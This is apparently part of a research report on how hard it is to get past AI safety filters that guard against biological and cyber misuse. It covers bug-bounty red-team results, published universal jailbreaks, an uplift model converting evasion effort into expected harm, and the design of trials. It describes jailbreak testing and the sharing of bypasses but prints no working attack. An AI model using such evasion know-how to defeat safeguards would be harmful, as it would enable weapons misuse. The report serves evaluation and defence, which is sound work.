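Anthropic also gave the testers help that ordinary users don't get. It described the design of the safeguards to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers in their first submission had passed and let them try once more. Real attackers have to judge the answers themselves, and a novice may be unable to.

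Government testers can get even deeper access. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that the Institute could examine the others separately. With this access, testers can quickly find weaknesses that might take an outsider much longer to find, so the hours they record probably understate the effort an outsider would need.

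It is hard to measure how long testers work, because they think and read between requests. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into periods of fixed length and counted every period in which a tester used the system. If the periods last five minutes, someone who sends one request at 10:02 and another at 10:41 is counted as working for ten minutes, even if they worked the whole time. The researchers therefore surveyed testers about their hours and used the answers to adjust the estimate. Testers may overstate their effort, which would inflate the estimate.

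To grade an answer, the researchers had helpful-only models answer the same question. They used those answers to list the points a useful reply would contain, and a language model counted how many of the points the tester's answer covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only average.

### What Anthropic's testers found

The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which Anthropic summarises as over 3,000 hours. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report passed on more than five.

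The result depended on the questions and the grading as well as the filters. Only four reports passed the hardest question, while more than 30 passed the easiest, so an easier set of questions would have made the same filters look much weaker. The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many passing answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. One report seemed to pass all ten questions, but only because of a mistake in how Anthropic installed the filters.

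The filters in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made them impractical for a public product. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attempted bypasses, compared with 14% for Claude without filters. But the red team had not attacked the milder version, so the team's thousands of hours of testing are evidence only about the original filters.

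The successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is more informative about filters that a company could release, because the four systems it tested each refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. The researchers used eight questions, kept the half-detail threshold, and offered maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. They called a bypass high-risk if it passed on more than five questions.

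| System | Queries from testers | High-risk bypasses | Per million queries | Hours that successful testers reported | Universal bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 on average, for the universal ones | 4 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 100, for the universal one | 1 |
| A cheap filter that refers suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 on average | None in the bounty programme |
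| The final system, which also checks the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 | None |

Testers in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the third system without finding a universal bypass. Experts outside the programme later found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme ends without a universal bypass, the reason may only be that the people who could find one didn't take part.

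The order of the table doesn't prove that each system was stronger than the last, because the test conditions also changed. Before testing the third system, Anthropic raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones for practice. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference to their first comparison.

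### Hours of the winners and hours of everyone

The tester who found the high-risk bypass in the final system reported 30 hours of work. All testers of that system spent about 1,736 hours in total. The 30-hour figure is a poor estimate of how long a typical tester would need, because it excludes the time spent by testers who tried and failed.

If every hour of work has the same small chance of success, the best estimate of the mean time to a bypass is

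total hours of all testers / number of bypasses found,

which is 1,736 hours here, nearly 60 times the winner's figure. With only one success, this estimate is very rough, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 300 hours to nearly 70,000. Luck could also account for the improvement over the oldest system. At that system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

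Testing that finds no universal bypass still provides evidence about how long one takes to find. If the mean time had been 1,575 hours, 4,720 hours of testing would have failed to find one only 5% of the time. The 2025 result is therefore fair evidence that the mean was longer than 1,575 hours for those testers and that system, though using the lower estimate of 3,242 hours of testing would reduce that threshold to about 1,100 hours.

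### A 40-fold difference, and what it covers

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert searched each model for a universal bypass that would make it answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The bypass worked on 98% of requests to the earlier model and 89% of requests to the later one.

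The expert needed only ten minutes with the earlier model because someone had already published a bypass, so the expert only had to find and apply it. For the later model, the expert had to develop a new one. The 40-fold figure therefore reflects what was publicly known as well as the strength of the safeguards, and the later model's advantage could disappear as soon as someone publishes the new bypass. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar one.

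Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the Institute's red team, reports that bypassing one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some developers protect their models much better than others. By the time of its report, the Institute had found universal bypasses for every system it had tested.

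More recent results show the same unevenness. The Institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT at the time, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to bypass their safeguards reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under $300 was enough for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Clymer and colleagues' novice has up to $30,000, so he could afford either bypass if he had the necessary skill.

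Developers' own figures are harder to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber bypasses, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 59% looks surprisingly low for a model that held up in FAR.AI's comparison, but the two results may be compatible. OpenAI gives the figure as a measure of the model's own refusals, and filters could block some requests that the model doesn't refuse. Neither percentage measures how many hours a determined person would need to get past the safeguards.

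Some tests of new models don't measure safeguards. For its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026), the Institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested versions of Anthropic's filters, but Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results for those tests.

### Is a bypassed answer as useful as an unrestricted one?

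Bypassing a model's safeguards may make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two of the bypasses to Claude Opus 4 while it took GPQA Diamond, a harmless but difficult multiple-choice science exam. Claude scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% with the first bypass and 49% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Claude therefore kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first bypass and about half with the second.

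The AI Security Institute, in contrast, found that its universal bypasses extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI's bypasses of DeepSeek-V4-Pro also left nearly all of that model's ability intact. The loss of ability therefore depends on the bypass, and an attacker who has several can use the one that reduces ability least, if he can tell which one that is.

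The thresholds testers use to define a successful bypass hide some of this variation. Under Anthropic's threshold, an answer with half the detail of an unrestricted one counts as a success. Half of a laboratory procedure might be very useful to a virologist who can fill in the rest, but useless to a beginner. A test that reports only how many hours a bypass took leaves out how much the attacker gained.

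### When one search serves everyone

Suppose the time a person needs to find a universal bypass follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 hours. This means that each hour brings the same chance of success, however long the person has already tried. If *n* people search independently, the chance that at least one has succeeded after *t* hours each is

1 − e^(−*nt*/100),

and the first success comes after 100/*n* hours on average. With 50 people, that is two hours each, or 100 hours in all.

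If the attackers keep their discoveries to themselves, each still needs 100 hours on average, and the group spends about 5,000 hours in total. If the first to succeed tells the others, they can all stop after about two hours. Later attackers need only the time to find the bypass and apply it, which took the Institute's expert ten minutes. The 100-hour average for one tester is then a poor measure of the barrier that most attackers face.

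The exact saving depends on the assumptions. In the next table, "learning" means that a person's chance of success in any hour grows in proportion to the time already spent.

| Who searches | Average hours each until the first bypass | Total hours by then |
|---|---|---|
| One person, mean 100 hours | 100 | 100 |
| 50 people, each with a mean of 100 hours | 2 | 100 |
| 50 people, each with a mean of 100 hours, with learning | 14 | 707 |
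| 49 novices with a mean of 1,000 hours and one expert with a mean of 10 | 6.7 | 336 |

When people improve with practice, a crowd is less efficient, because 50 people who work for two hours each are all still beginners. Including a single expert makes the crowd more efficient. The average person in a group with one expert would need 980 hours to find a bypass alone, but the group finds one in under seven hours per person, and the expert is the one who finds it two times in three.

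An uplift trial can easily miss the effect of people sharing a bypass. If 50 participants work separately for two hours each, about one will find the bypass, and *q*, the share who get past the safeguards, will be about 2%. If they can talk to one another and the bypass is easy to copy, *q* could approach 100% with the same people, model and safeguards. Active Site's laboratory trial blocked messaging between participants, so a safeguard trial with the same design would produce a *q* closer to 2%.

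Attackers have a reason to keep a bypass secret, because a developer who learns of it may fix the weakness. Hobbyists and researchers who publish bypasses don't share that concern, and attackers can use what they publish.

### After release

Once a model is public, far more people can look for ways past its safeguards. If ten thousand curious users spend ten minutes each, they put in 1,667 hours, almost as many as all the testers of Anthropic's final system combined. Their time is probably less productive, because few of them learn much in ten minutes, but some will be experts and the search has no set end. A test before release therefore measures how well the safeguards hold up against a limited search.

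Developers try to benefit from some of this effort. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay bounties for bypasses that produce answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI has also opened a public bounty for other ways of misusing its products, even if they involve no conventional security flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute said such programmes could be useful.

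In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting bypasses. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that those developers dispute how serious a bypass is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

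The speed of repair matters as much as the difficulty of the search. Suppose attackers together need *M* days to find a new bypass, the developer needs *R* days to repair it, and the attackers start searching again only when the old one stops working. A working bypass then exists for a share

R / (M + R)

of the time.

| Time to find a new bypass | Repair takes 1 day | Repair takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|
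| 1 day | 50% | 88% |
| 30 days | 3% | 19% |

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, which would put it in the middle column if it learned of every bypass immediately. The shares would be higher if the developer never heard of some bypasses, since it couldn't repair them, or if attackers kept searching while an old bypass still worked, since they would have another ready when it was fixed.

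There is little evidence on how long real repairs last. The closest comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who redesigned their first system in response to its bypasses. One tester still found a universal bypass for the new system after 100 hours of work.

A bypass fixed in one model can also work again in a later one. OpenAI therefore ran regression tests on GPT-6 Astra, retrying the bypasses found in earlier rounds, and then used its newest automated attackers to look for others. Two months later, it found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to bypasses, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), judges that this only partly solved the problem. A developer that relied on the previous model's results would have missed the decline.

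Bans make it harder for real attackers than for testers to search for ways past safeguards. Anthropic's testers sent the final system about 114 queries an hour, many of which the filters would have blocked, and an ordinary account that did the same would probably attract attention. OpenAI also tightens its safeguards for accounts it considers high-risk. But a banned attacker may only have to buy another account. Testers could measure this added cost by working under the provider's normal rules and recording how many accounts they lose.

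### What official guidance and proposed standards ask for

Under the AI Security Institute's principles, the developer decides how strong the attacker is and how long to wait between tests. The principles are recommendations, so they cannot compel a developer to test more than once. In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* was still in its second public draft in January 2025, with separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. Anthropic's May 2025 standard also leaves the attacker's strength open, since persistent misuse could come from a novice working for a weekend or a team working for a year.

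*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across companies. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. Because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers, it recommends doing this for each major version of the product. It also recommends that developers explain how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. It adds that most current evaluations leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

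Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a shared scale that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed for rating individual bypasses. Raters give each bypass zero to three points each for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it covers, how easily someone can use it and how easily someone can find it. A bypass that adds nothing to what existing tools offer gets zero for capability, so the score makes the same comparison as an uplift trial with a control arm. The scale concerns cyberattacks, and the Forum advised against relying on the draft while it was open for comment, until 21 December 2026.

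## How can that effort be turned into an estimate of uplift?

How much the effort of evading safeguards hinders a novice depends on how many answers they need, how long they are willing to work and how well they would do without AI. Clymer and colleagues combine these factors in an *uplift model*, a set of equations that converts evasion effort into added harm. The AI Security Institute, which worked on the paper, presents the model as one way, but not the only way, to connect safeguard tests with release decisions.

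### Time as the price of success

The equations cover novices who pursue one route to large-scale harm, using an AI system that Clymer and colleagues call the *assistant*. An *attempt* counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it. Threat specialists estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage a successful attempt does (*D*), and how long attackers work before they stop.

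The specialists also estimate how the chance of success grows with the number of days worked, *t*. There are three such curves:

- p_none(t), with no AI assistant;
- p_pre(t), with an assistant that has no safeguards;
- p_post(t), with the same assistant and its safeguards.

The first two come from expert judgement and, for p_pre, from tests of what the assistant can do. The developer calculates the third from p_pre, the number of requests a novice makes per day (*Q*), and *E(r)*, the evasion cost in days for *r* requests. Red-team tests supply E(r). For each account that a tester would have lost, the developer adds a time penalty, which a separate team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks. The curves are linked by

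p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, an attacker has made *r* requests after r/Q days. With them he reaches the same point E(r) days later, and his chance of success is then what it would have been on the earlier date. Uplift is

U = a × D × (average p_post − average p_none),

where the averages run over attackers who invest different amounts of time.

The paper's formula for the world without an assistant uses p_pre instead of p_none. This must be a slip, since the paper's definitions assign p_none to that world. The printed version would compare a safeguarded assistant with an unrestricted one, so any effective safeguard would make the assistant appear to reduce harm.

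### An invented case

Suppose half of the attackers spend 30 days and half spend 60. Without an assistant, the chance of success after t days is t/30 percent, so it reaches 1% after 30 days. With an unsafeguarded assistant, it is 0.2t percent. Attackers make five requests a day, and they spend an extra 0.1 days evading safeguards for each answer.

An answer then takes 0.3 days: 0.2 of ordinary work and 0.1 of evasion. In 30 days an attacker gets 100 answers, which would have taken him 20 days without safeguards. His chance of success is therefore p_pre(20), or 4%. By the same calculation, an attacker with 60 days has an 8% chance.

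| Situation | 30-day attacker | 60-day attacker | Average | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 2% | 1.5% | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6% | 12% | 9% | 7.5 points |
| Safeguards cost 0.1 days per answer | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4.5 points |
| Each attacker finds a universal bypass after 10 days | 4% | 10% | 7% | 5.5 points |
| One attacker shares the bypass with all the others | 6% | 12% | 9% | 7.5 points |

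If two novices a year make a serious attempt, an uplift of 4.5 percentage points means 0.09 extra successes a year, or one about every 11 years. The developer multiplies the 0.09 by the damage per success and compares the result with its threshold.

The 30-day attacker does equally well with either kind of evasion, because evading the safeguards for 100 answers takes him ten days in both cases. The 60-day attacker does better with a universal bypass, since he spends the ten days only once. A developer therefore needs to know how long attackers' projects last as well as how long a bypass takes to find.

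Clymer and colleagues' equation for p_post needs a lower limit. If evasion took two days per answer, the 30-day attacker would get about 14 answers and have a 0.5% chance of success, half his chance without the assistant. An attacker who realised this would ignore the assistant, so the calculation should use whichever of p_post and p_none is higher. Even that may overstate the risk, because an attacker who wastes ten days before giving up on the assistant has only 20 left for the project.

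Using the average evasion cost can also give the wrong uplift. Suppose one attacker in ten finds a published bypass at once, and the other nine would each need 100 days to find their own. The average cost is 90 days, longer than either kind of project, so a developer who puts it into the equation calculates zero uplift. But the attackers who find the published bypass have a 9% chance of success and the rest have 1.5%, for an average of 2.25% and an uplift of 0.75 percentage points. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, so a developer can avoid this mistake by calculating the success rate for each possible cost and then averaging the rates.

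### What the attacker would otherwise use

So far, the baseline has been an attacker with no AI. Suppose instead that everyone can use a weaker open-weight model, which gives a 0.1t percent chance of success. The two kinds of attacker then succeed 3% and 6% of the time without the assistant, an average of 4.5%, so the safeguarded assistant adds 1.5 percentage points instead of 4.5.

Such a baseline is fairly realistic. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found that open-weight models were "quite comparable" in capability to frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She says many capable actors could do this, though that group may not include novices.

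The baseline falls if some attackers don't use the open model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined when a company could weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without raising the total risk of misuse. They wrote that this requires attackers to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

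These conditions have large effects in the invented case. If only half of the attackers know about the open model and can run it, the baseline is 3% and the safeguarded assistant's uplift is 3 points. Uplift can also rise without any change in the baseline if attackers combine the two models, for example by using the safeguarded assistant for most of the work and taking refused requests to the open model. The virologists' platform did this with another developer's model. If this preserved seven-eighths of the unrestricted assistant's advantage over no AI, the average success rate would be about 8.1%. Uplift over the open model would then be 3.6 points, more than twice the 1.5 points from the simple comparison.

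An available open model also limits what better safeguards can achieve. When evasion takes 0.2 days per answer, the safeguarded assistant and the open model give the same chance of success. If the developer makes evasion take longer, an informed attacker will switch to the open model, and his chance of success will not fall any further.

The choice of baseline matters more as models are released repeatedly. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose the success rate starts at 1.5% and five successive models each add 1.5 points. Each developer can truthfully report a small uplift over a baseline that includes the previous model, but the success rate has risen to 9%.

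The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can add up to a substantial increase. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

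Both figures are correct. The 4.5 points are what AI adds in total for someone using this assistant, and the 1.5 points are what this release adds to what attackers already had. A developer could report both, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### Six assumptions and an attacker who adapts

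Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their equations and say that some are false. They argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing the inputs so that any error overstates the risk. An adaptive attacker mostly causes errors that understate it.

| Assumption | What an adaptive attacker may do | Effect on estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | Finish sooner with a capable assistant and a ready-made bypass | Too low |
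| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | Begin because the assistant makes the plan look feasible | Too low |
| | Drop the plan after refusals | Too high |
| Attempts are independent | Share a bypass | Too low |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Use it to choose a more damaging plan | Too low |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | Skip refused requests or take them elsewhere | Too low |
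| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | Make more requests while a bypass works | Too low |

The link between p_post and p_pre holds only if the attacker insists on an answer to every request he would have made anyway. In the invented case, insisting reduces uplift from 7.5 points to 4.5, a loss of 40% of the assistant's advantage. If he skipped the refused requests and lost only a quarter of the advantage, uplift would be about 5.6 points. Skipping is better for him whenever the refused requests account for less than 40% of the benefit. If a project depends on a few heavily guarded answers, they may account for nearly all of the benefit, in which case the assumption introduces little error.

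The design of the red-team test offsets some of this error. Clymer and colleagues let testers fulfil the requests in any order, so they can begin with the easiest. The measured effort for the first answers is therefore lower than it would be for an attacker who needed them in a set order, which raises the estimated risk. This accounts for attackers who reorder or reword their requests, but not for those who use a second model.

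If all the attackers share one bypass, uplift rises from 5.5 points to 7.5, because only the discoverer spends ten days on it. The formula for average harm still holds when attempts aren't independent, as long as it uses the right chance of success for each attempt. That chance now depends on what other people have found. Sharing also means that attempts tend to succeed in the same period, which could overwhelm an emergency response planned for one attack at a time.

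In Clymer and colleagues' scenario, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. Daily repairs to the safeguards are then very effective. Suppose that in the invented case, where attackers make five requests a day, each day's requests need a new bypass that takes ten days to find. Evasion then takes two days per answer, the novice does better without the assistant, and uplift is zero. If he could use all the answers he obtained before the repair, one ten-day search would serve the whole project and uplift would be 5.5 points.

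Neither extreme is realistic. Many questions arise only as the work goes on, and a burst of requests is more likely to lead to a ban. But the estimate ranges from 0 to 5.5 points depending on how we assume a novice spreads out his questions, and red-team tests don't measure this. Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound on the number of requests for the whole project.

**Time and the number of attempts.** The equations assume that the same number of attackers invest the same number of days in all three worlds. The Lucas critique gives a reason to doubt this, because people take the safeguards into account when they decide whether to attack and how long to continue. If refusals discouraged half of the 60-day attackers into stopping after 30 days, the average success rate with safeguards would be 5% and uplift would be 3.5 percentage points. If useful early answers persuaded all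 the 30-day attackers to continue for 60 days, the success rate would be 8% and uplift would be 6.5 points.

An assistant could also attract new attackers. With two attempts a year, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.09 expected successes. If it leads a third person to try, expected successes rise from 0.03 without the assistant to 0.18 with it, an increase of 0.15. Guerra says it is hard to assess whether AI might motivate someone to cause harm, so specialists have little basis for estimating how many new attackers there would be.

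Some evidence suggests that AI does more than save attackers time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of attack, with separate estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage done. Current AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine. All four factors contributed, and none was the main one across the scenarios. The models rely on expert estimates, and the paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. But the results suggest that a calculation that holds the number of attackers and the damage fixed leaves out part of the uplift.

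*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a method in which analysts set a baseline from historical data, then ask experts how much a given benchmark score would change each factor. They represent each answer as a range and sample from the ranges many times to see how much the total could vary. The method can account for attackers becoming more numerous or ambitious, but its links between benchmark scores and attacks are expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues' equations rely on fewer guesses because they hold more factors fixed.

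A developer could correct for all these errors by assuming the worst, for example that every attacker receives a free universal bypass. In the invented case this gives an uplift of 7.5 points, the same as without safeguards, so the red-team results no longer affect the estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A less conservative option is to estimate the chance that a bypass becomes public. If that chance is 10% and uplift is otherwise 4.5 points, the expected uplift is 4.8 points.

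### When safeguards fail suddenly

An estimate made before release goes out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests of models from ten developers with 542 biology prompts. Most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. This shows that a provider's refusals can change substantially within weeks, though not that dangerous requests became easier. A new public bypass could also change E(r) overnight.

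Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure. Their program starts attempts at random times, and each attacker's chance of success rises along the p_post curve. On a chosen day, a universal bypass becomes available and the safeguards stop working. An attacker who is partway through an attempt keeps his progress and continues along the faster p_pre curve. The program records how many attempts succeed each day and repeats the simulation many times.

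Take a 60-day attacker from the invented case who is on day 30 when the bypass appears. His chance of success so far is 4%, which an unrestricted assistant would have given him after 20 days. He has 30 days left, so he finishes where an unrestricted attacker would be after 50 days, at 10%. (The paper's pseudo-code adds the first 4% again at this step, giving 14%, more than the 12% he would reach with an unrestricted assistant from the first day. If the published simulation did the same, it overstated the risk.)

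The failure therefore raises risk gradually, as attackers who have had the bypass for longer finish their projects. The next table shows this for the invented case, with equal numbers of 30-day and 60-day attackers finishing every day.

| Days since the bypass appeared | 30-day attackers finishing | 60-day attackers finishing | Average | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4.5 points |
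| 15 | 5% | 9% | 7% | 5.5 points |
| 30 | 6% | 10% | 8% | 6.5 points |
| 45 | 6% | 11% | 8.5% | 7 points |
| 60 | 6% | 12% | 9% | 7.5 points |

In Clymer and colleagues' example, risk exceeds the developer's threshold three months after the bypass appears. They assume the developer needs at most one month to strengthen the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the assistant, so it would have at least two months to spare.

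The three months depend on the example's invented inputs. A developer with a threshold of 7 points would have 45 days, but one with a threshold of 6 points would have about 22, too few for a one-month response. Even a successful repair takes time to reduce risk, because attackers keep what they have already learned. If the developer repaired the safeguards on day 30, uplift would still be 5.5 points on day 60 and would not return to 4.5 until day 90.

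The developer must also find out about the bypass. If attackers used it secretly for 30 days and the repair took another 30, uplift would reach the full 7.5 points before the repair was finished. Clymer and colleagues propose that a red team search continuously after release, including on social media and black markets, so that the developer learns of a bypass about as soon as attackers can. This would work better for a published bypass than for one that a small group keeps secret.

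A month seems a reasonable allowance for the repair. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity test when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off. SecureBio reported this on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated version refused every request in that test. But SecureBio had told OpenAI exactly where the weakness was, and the filters in the production versions had blocked those requests throughout. The week therefore covers only the repair, not the time needed to detect a weakness, and no attackers were already at work.

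Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for some kinds of harm:

- **Fast harms.** If a bypass lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response comes too late. This could apply to some cyberattacks, where an attacker who already has access to a system may need little more time. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question.
- **Harms that need few answers.** At 0.1 days per answer, an attacker who needs only five answers loses half a day. Safeguards that impose a cost per request protect best against long projects with many questions.
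- **Harms with many routes.** Testers can't try every kind of malicious software, for instance. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, on the reasoning that if people can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

### The safety case

The uplift estimate is one part of the safety case, the developer's written argument for release. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Clymer and colleagues support this with three other claims. The first is that the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the route that the developer has studied. The second is that the risk along that route stays below the threshold while the safeguards and response policies are in place. The third is that the safeguards will remain in place, or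 improve, for as long as the assistant is available.

Organised groups, the best-documented attackers, are a weak point in the claim about novices. To exclude these groups, the developer must argue that they gain too little from the assistant to matter, perhaps because they already have the expertise. A red-team result can't support that argument, which would need something like an uplift trial with skilled participants.

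The claim about risk along the route requires the developer to show that its estimate, projected one month ahead, is conservative. Part of the evidence concerns the red team. The testers should be more skilled than a novice, have at least the same resources, and earn large payments for success. They should own no shares in the developer, because shareholders might prefer the assistant to pass.

Expert assessment is the only evidence offered for several other steps, including the choice of requests and the six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A critic can dispute a particular number in the model and recalculate, which isn't possible with a general judgement that safeguards are strong enough.

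### From success rates to catastrophes

Other researchers have estimated the effect of AI on catastrophic risk without modelling the effort needed to evade safeguards. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from the share of science graduates who could make a dangerous pathogen. It estimates that if AI raised this share by 10 percentage points, and also helped such people plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities.

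The two studies agree on a rise of five to seven times, but all of these figures are based on judgement, and the studies don't independently confirm Clymer and colleagues' method. They do provide a check on the damage side of the calculation, where a developer would otherwise have to choose values for *a* and *D* on its own.

Forecasters also doubt that uplift in a trial carries over fully into risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them to suppose that a future repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial found that models made participants five times as successful. The forecasters associated this result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The uplift model would give five times the harm, because it holds the number of attempts and the damage from each success fixed.

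A fivefold gain for the people an assistant helps is consistent with a doubling of total risk if those people account for only some of the existing risk. If they account for a quarter of it, and the assistant multiplies the risk from them by five while the rest stays the same, the total becomes 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2 times its existing level. A trial can measure the fivefold gain, but the one-quarter share has to be estimated from other evidence.

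## How should the safeguarded arm of a trial be designed and analysed?

The uplift model relies on assumptions about when attackers give up and whether they take refused requests elsewhere. Organisers of a trial with a safeguarded arm can observe both, but what they see depends on the task they set, the people they recruit and the rules they impose.

### A task that the safeguards cover

A safeguarded arm tests very little if the model hardly ever refuses, which may be what happened in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that two versions of Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of a leading set of misuse questions without refusing. They therefore generated harder questions and kept only those that weak models got wrong, safeguarded models refused, and strong models agreed on when they answered.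 Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions met these criteria.

A trial needs a task that control participants mostly fail, that the safeguarded model resists helping with, and that the helpful-only model can help with. Harmless laboratory work is usually unsuitable because providers have no reason to make their models resist helping with it.

Organisers could set a dangerous task on paper, as Amazon did, or ask the provider to guard a harmless subject during the trial as if it were dangerous. Participants could then try hard to get past the safeguards without learning anything hazardous. With a harmless subject, though, a filter built for one trial may be weaker than one the provider has refined for months, and control participants will find the information more easily than they would find dangerous information.

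### Six designs

In the simplest design, researchers give participants the released model, pay them by the hour and let them respond to refusals as they like. This is cheap, and it raises few ethical problems because participants only do what any customer can do. But ordinary volunteers have little reason to persist, so the trial will underestimate the uplift a committed attacker would get. The design suits a narrower claim, such as that the safeguards stop casual attempts.

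Organisers can encourage people to persist by offering a bonus for completing the task. Under the crude decision rule from the discussion of the Lucas critique, a bonus worth five hours of work keeps a person retrying until their chance of getting through falls below 3.3%, and one worth 50 hours until it falls below 0.33%. At $30 an hour, the larger bonus is $1,500, so if 120 of the 600 people in the safeguarded arm completed the task, their bonuses would cost $180,000.

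The control arm needs the same bonus, or the comparison would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the money. Paskov and colleagues note that incentives may also tempt control participants to cheat. Organisers can learn more by varying the bonus. If people offered $1,500 get through no more often than people offered $300, they probably lack skill rather than motivation, and a more committed novice might do no better. The main ethical problem is that organisers would be paying novices to practise getting past safeguards, which is a good reason to choose a harmless subject.

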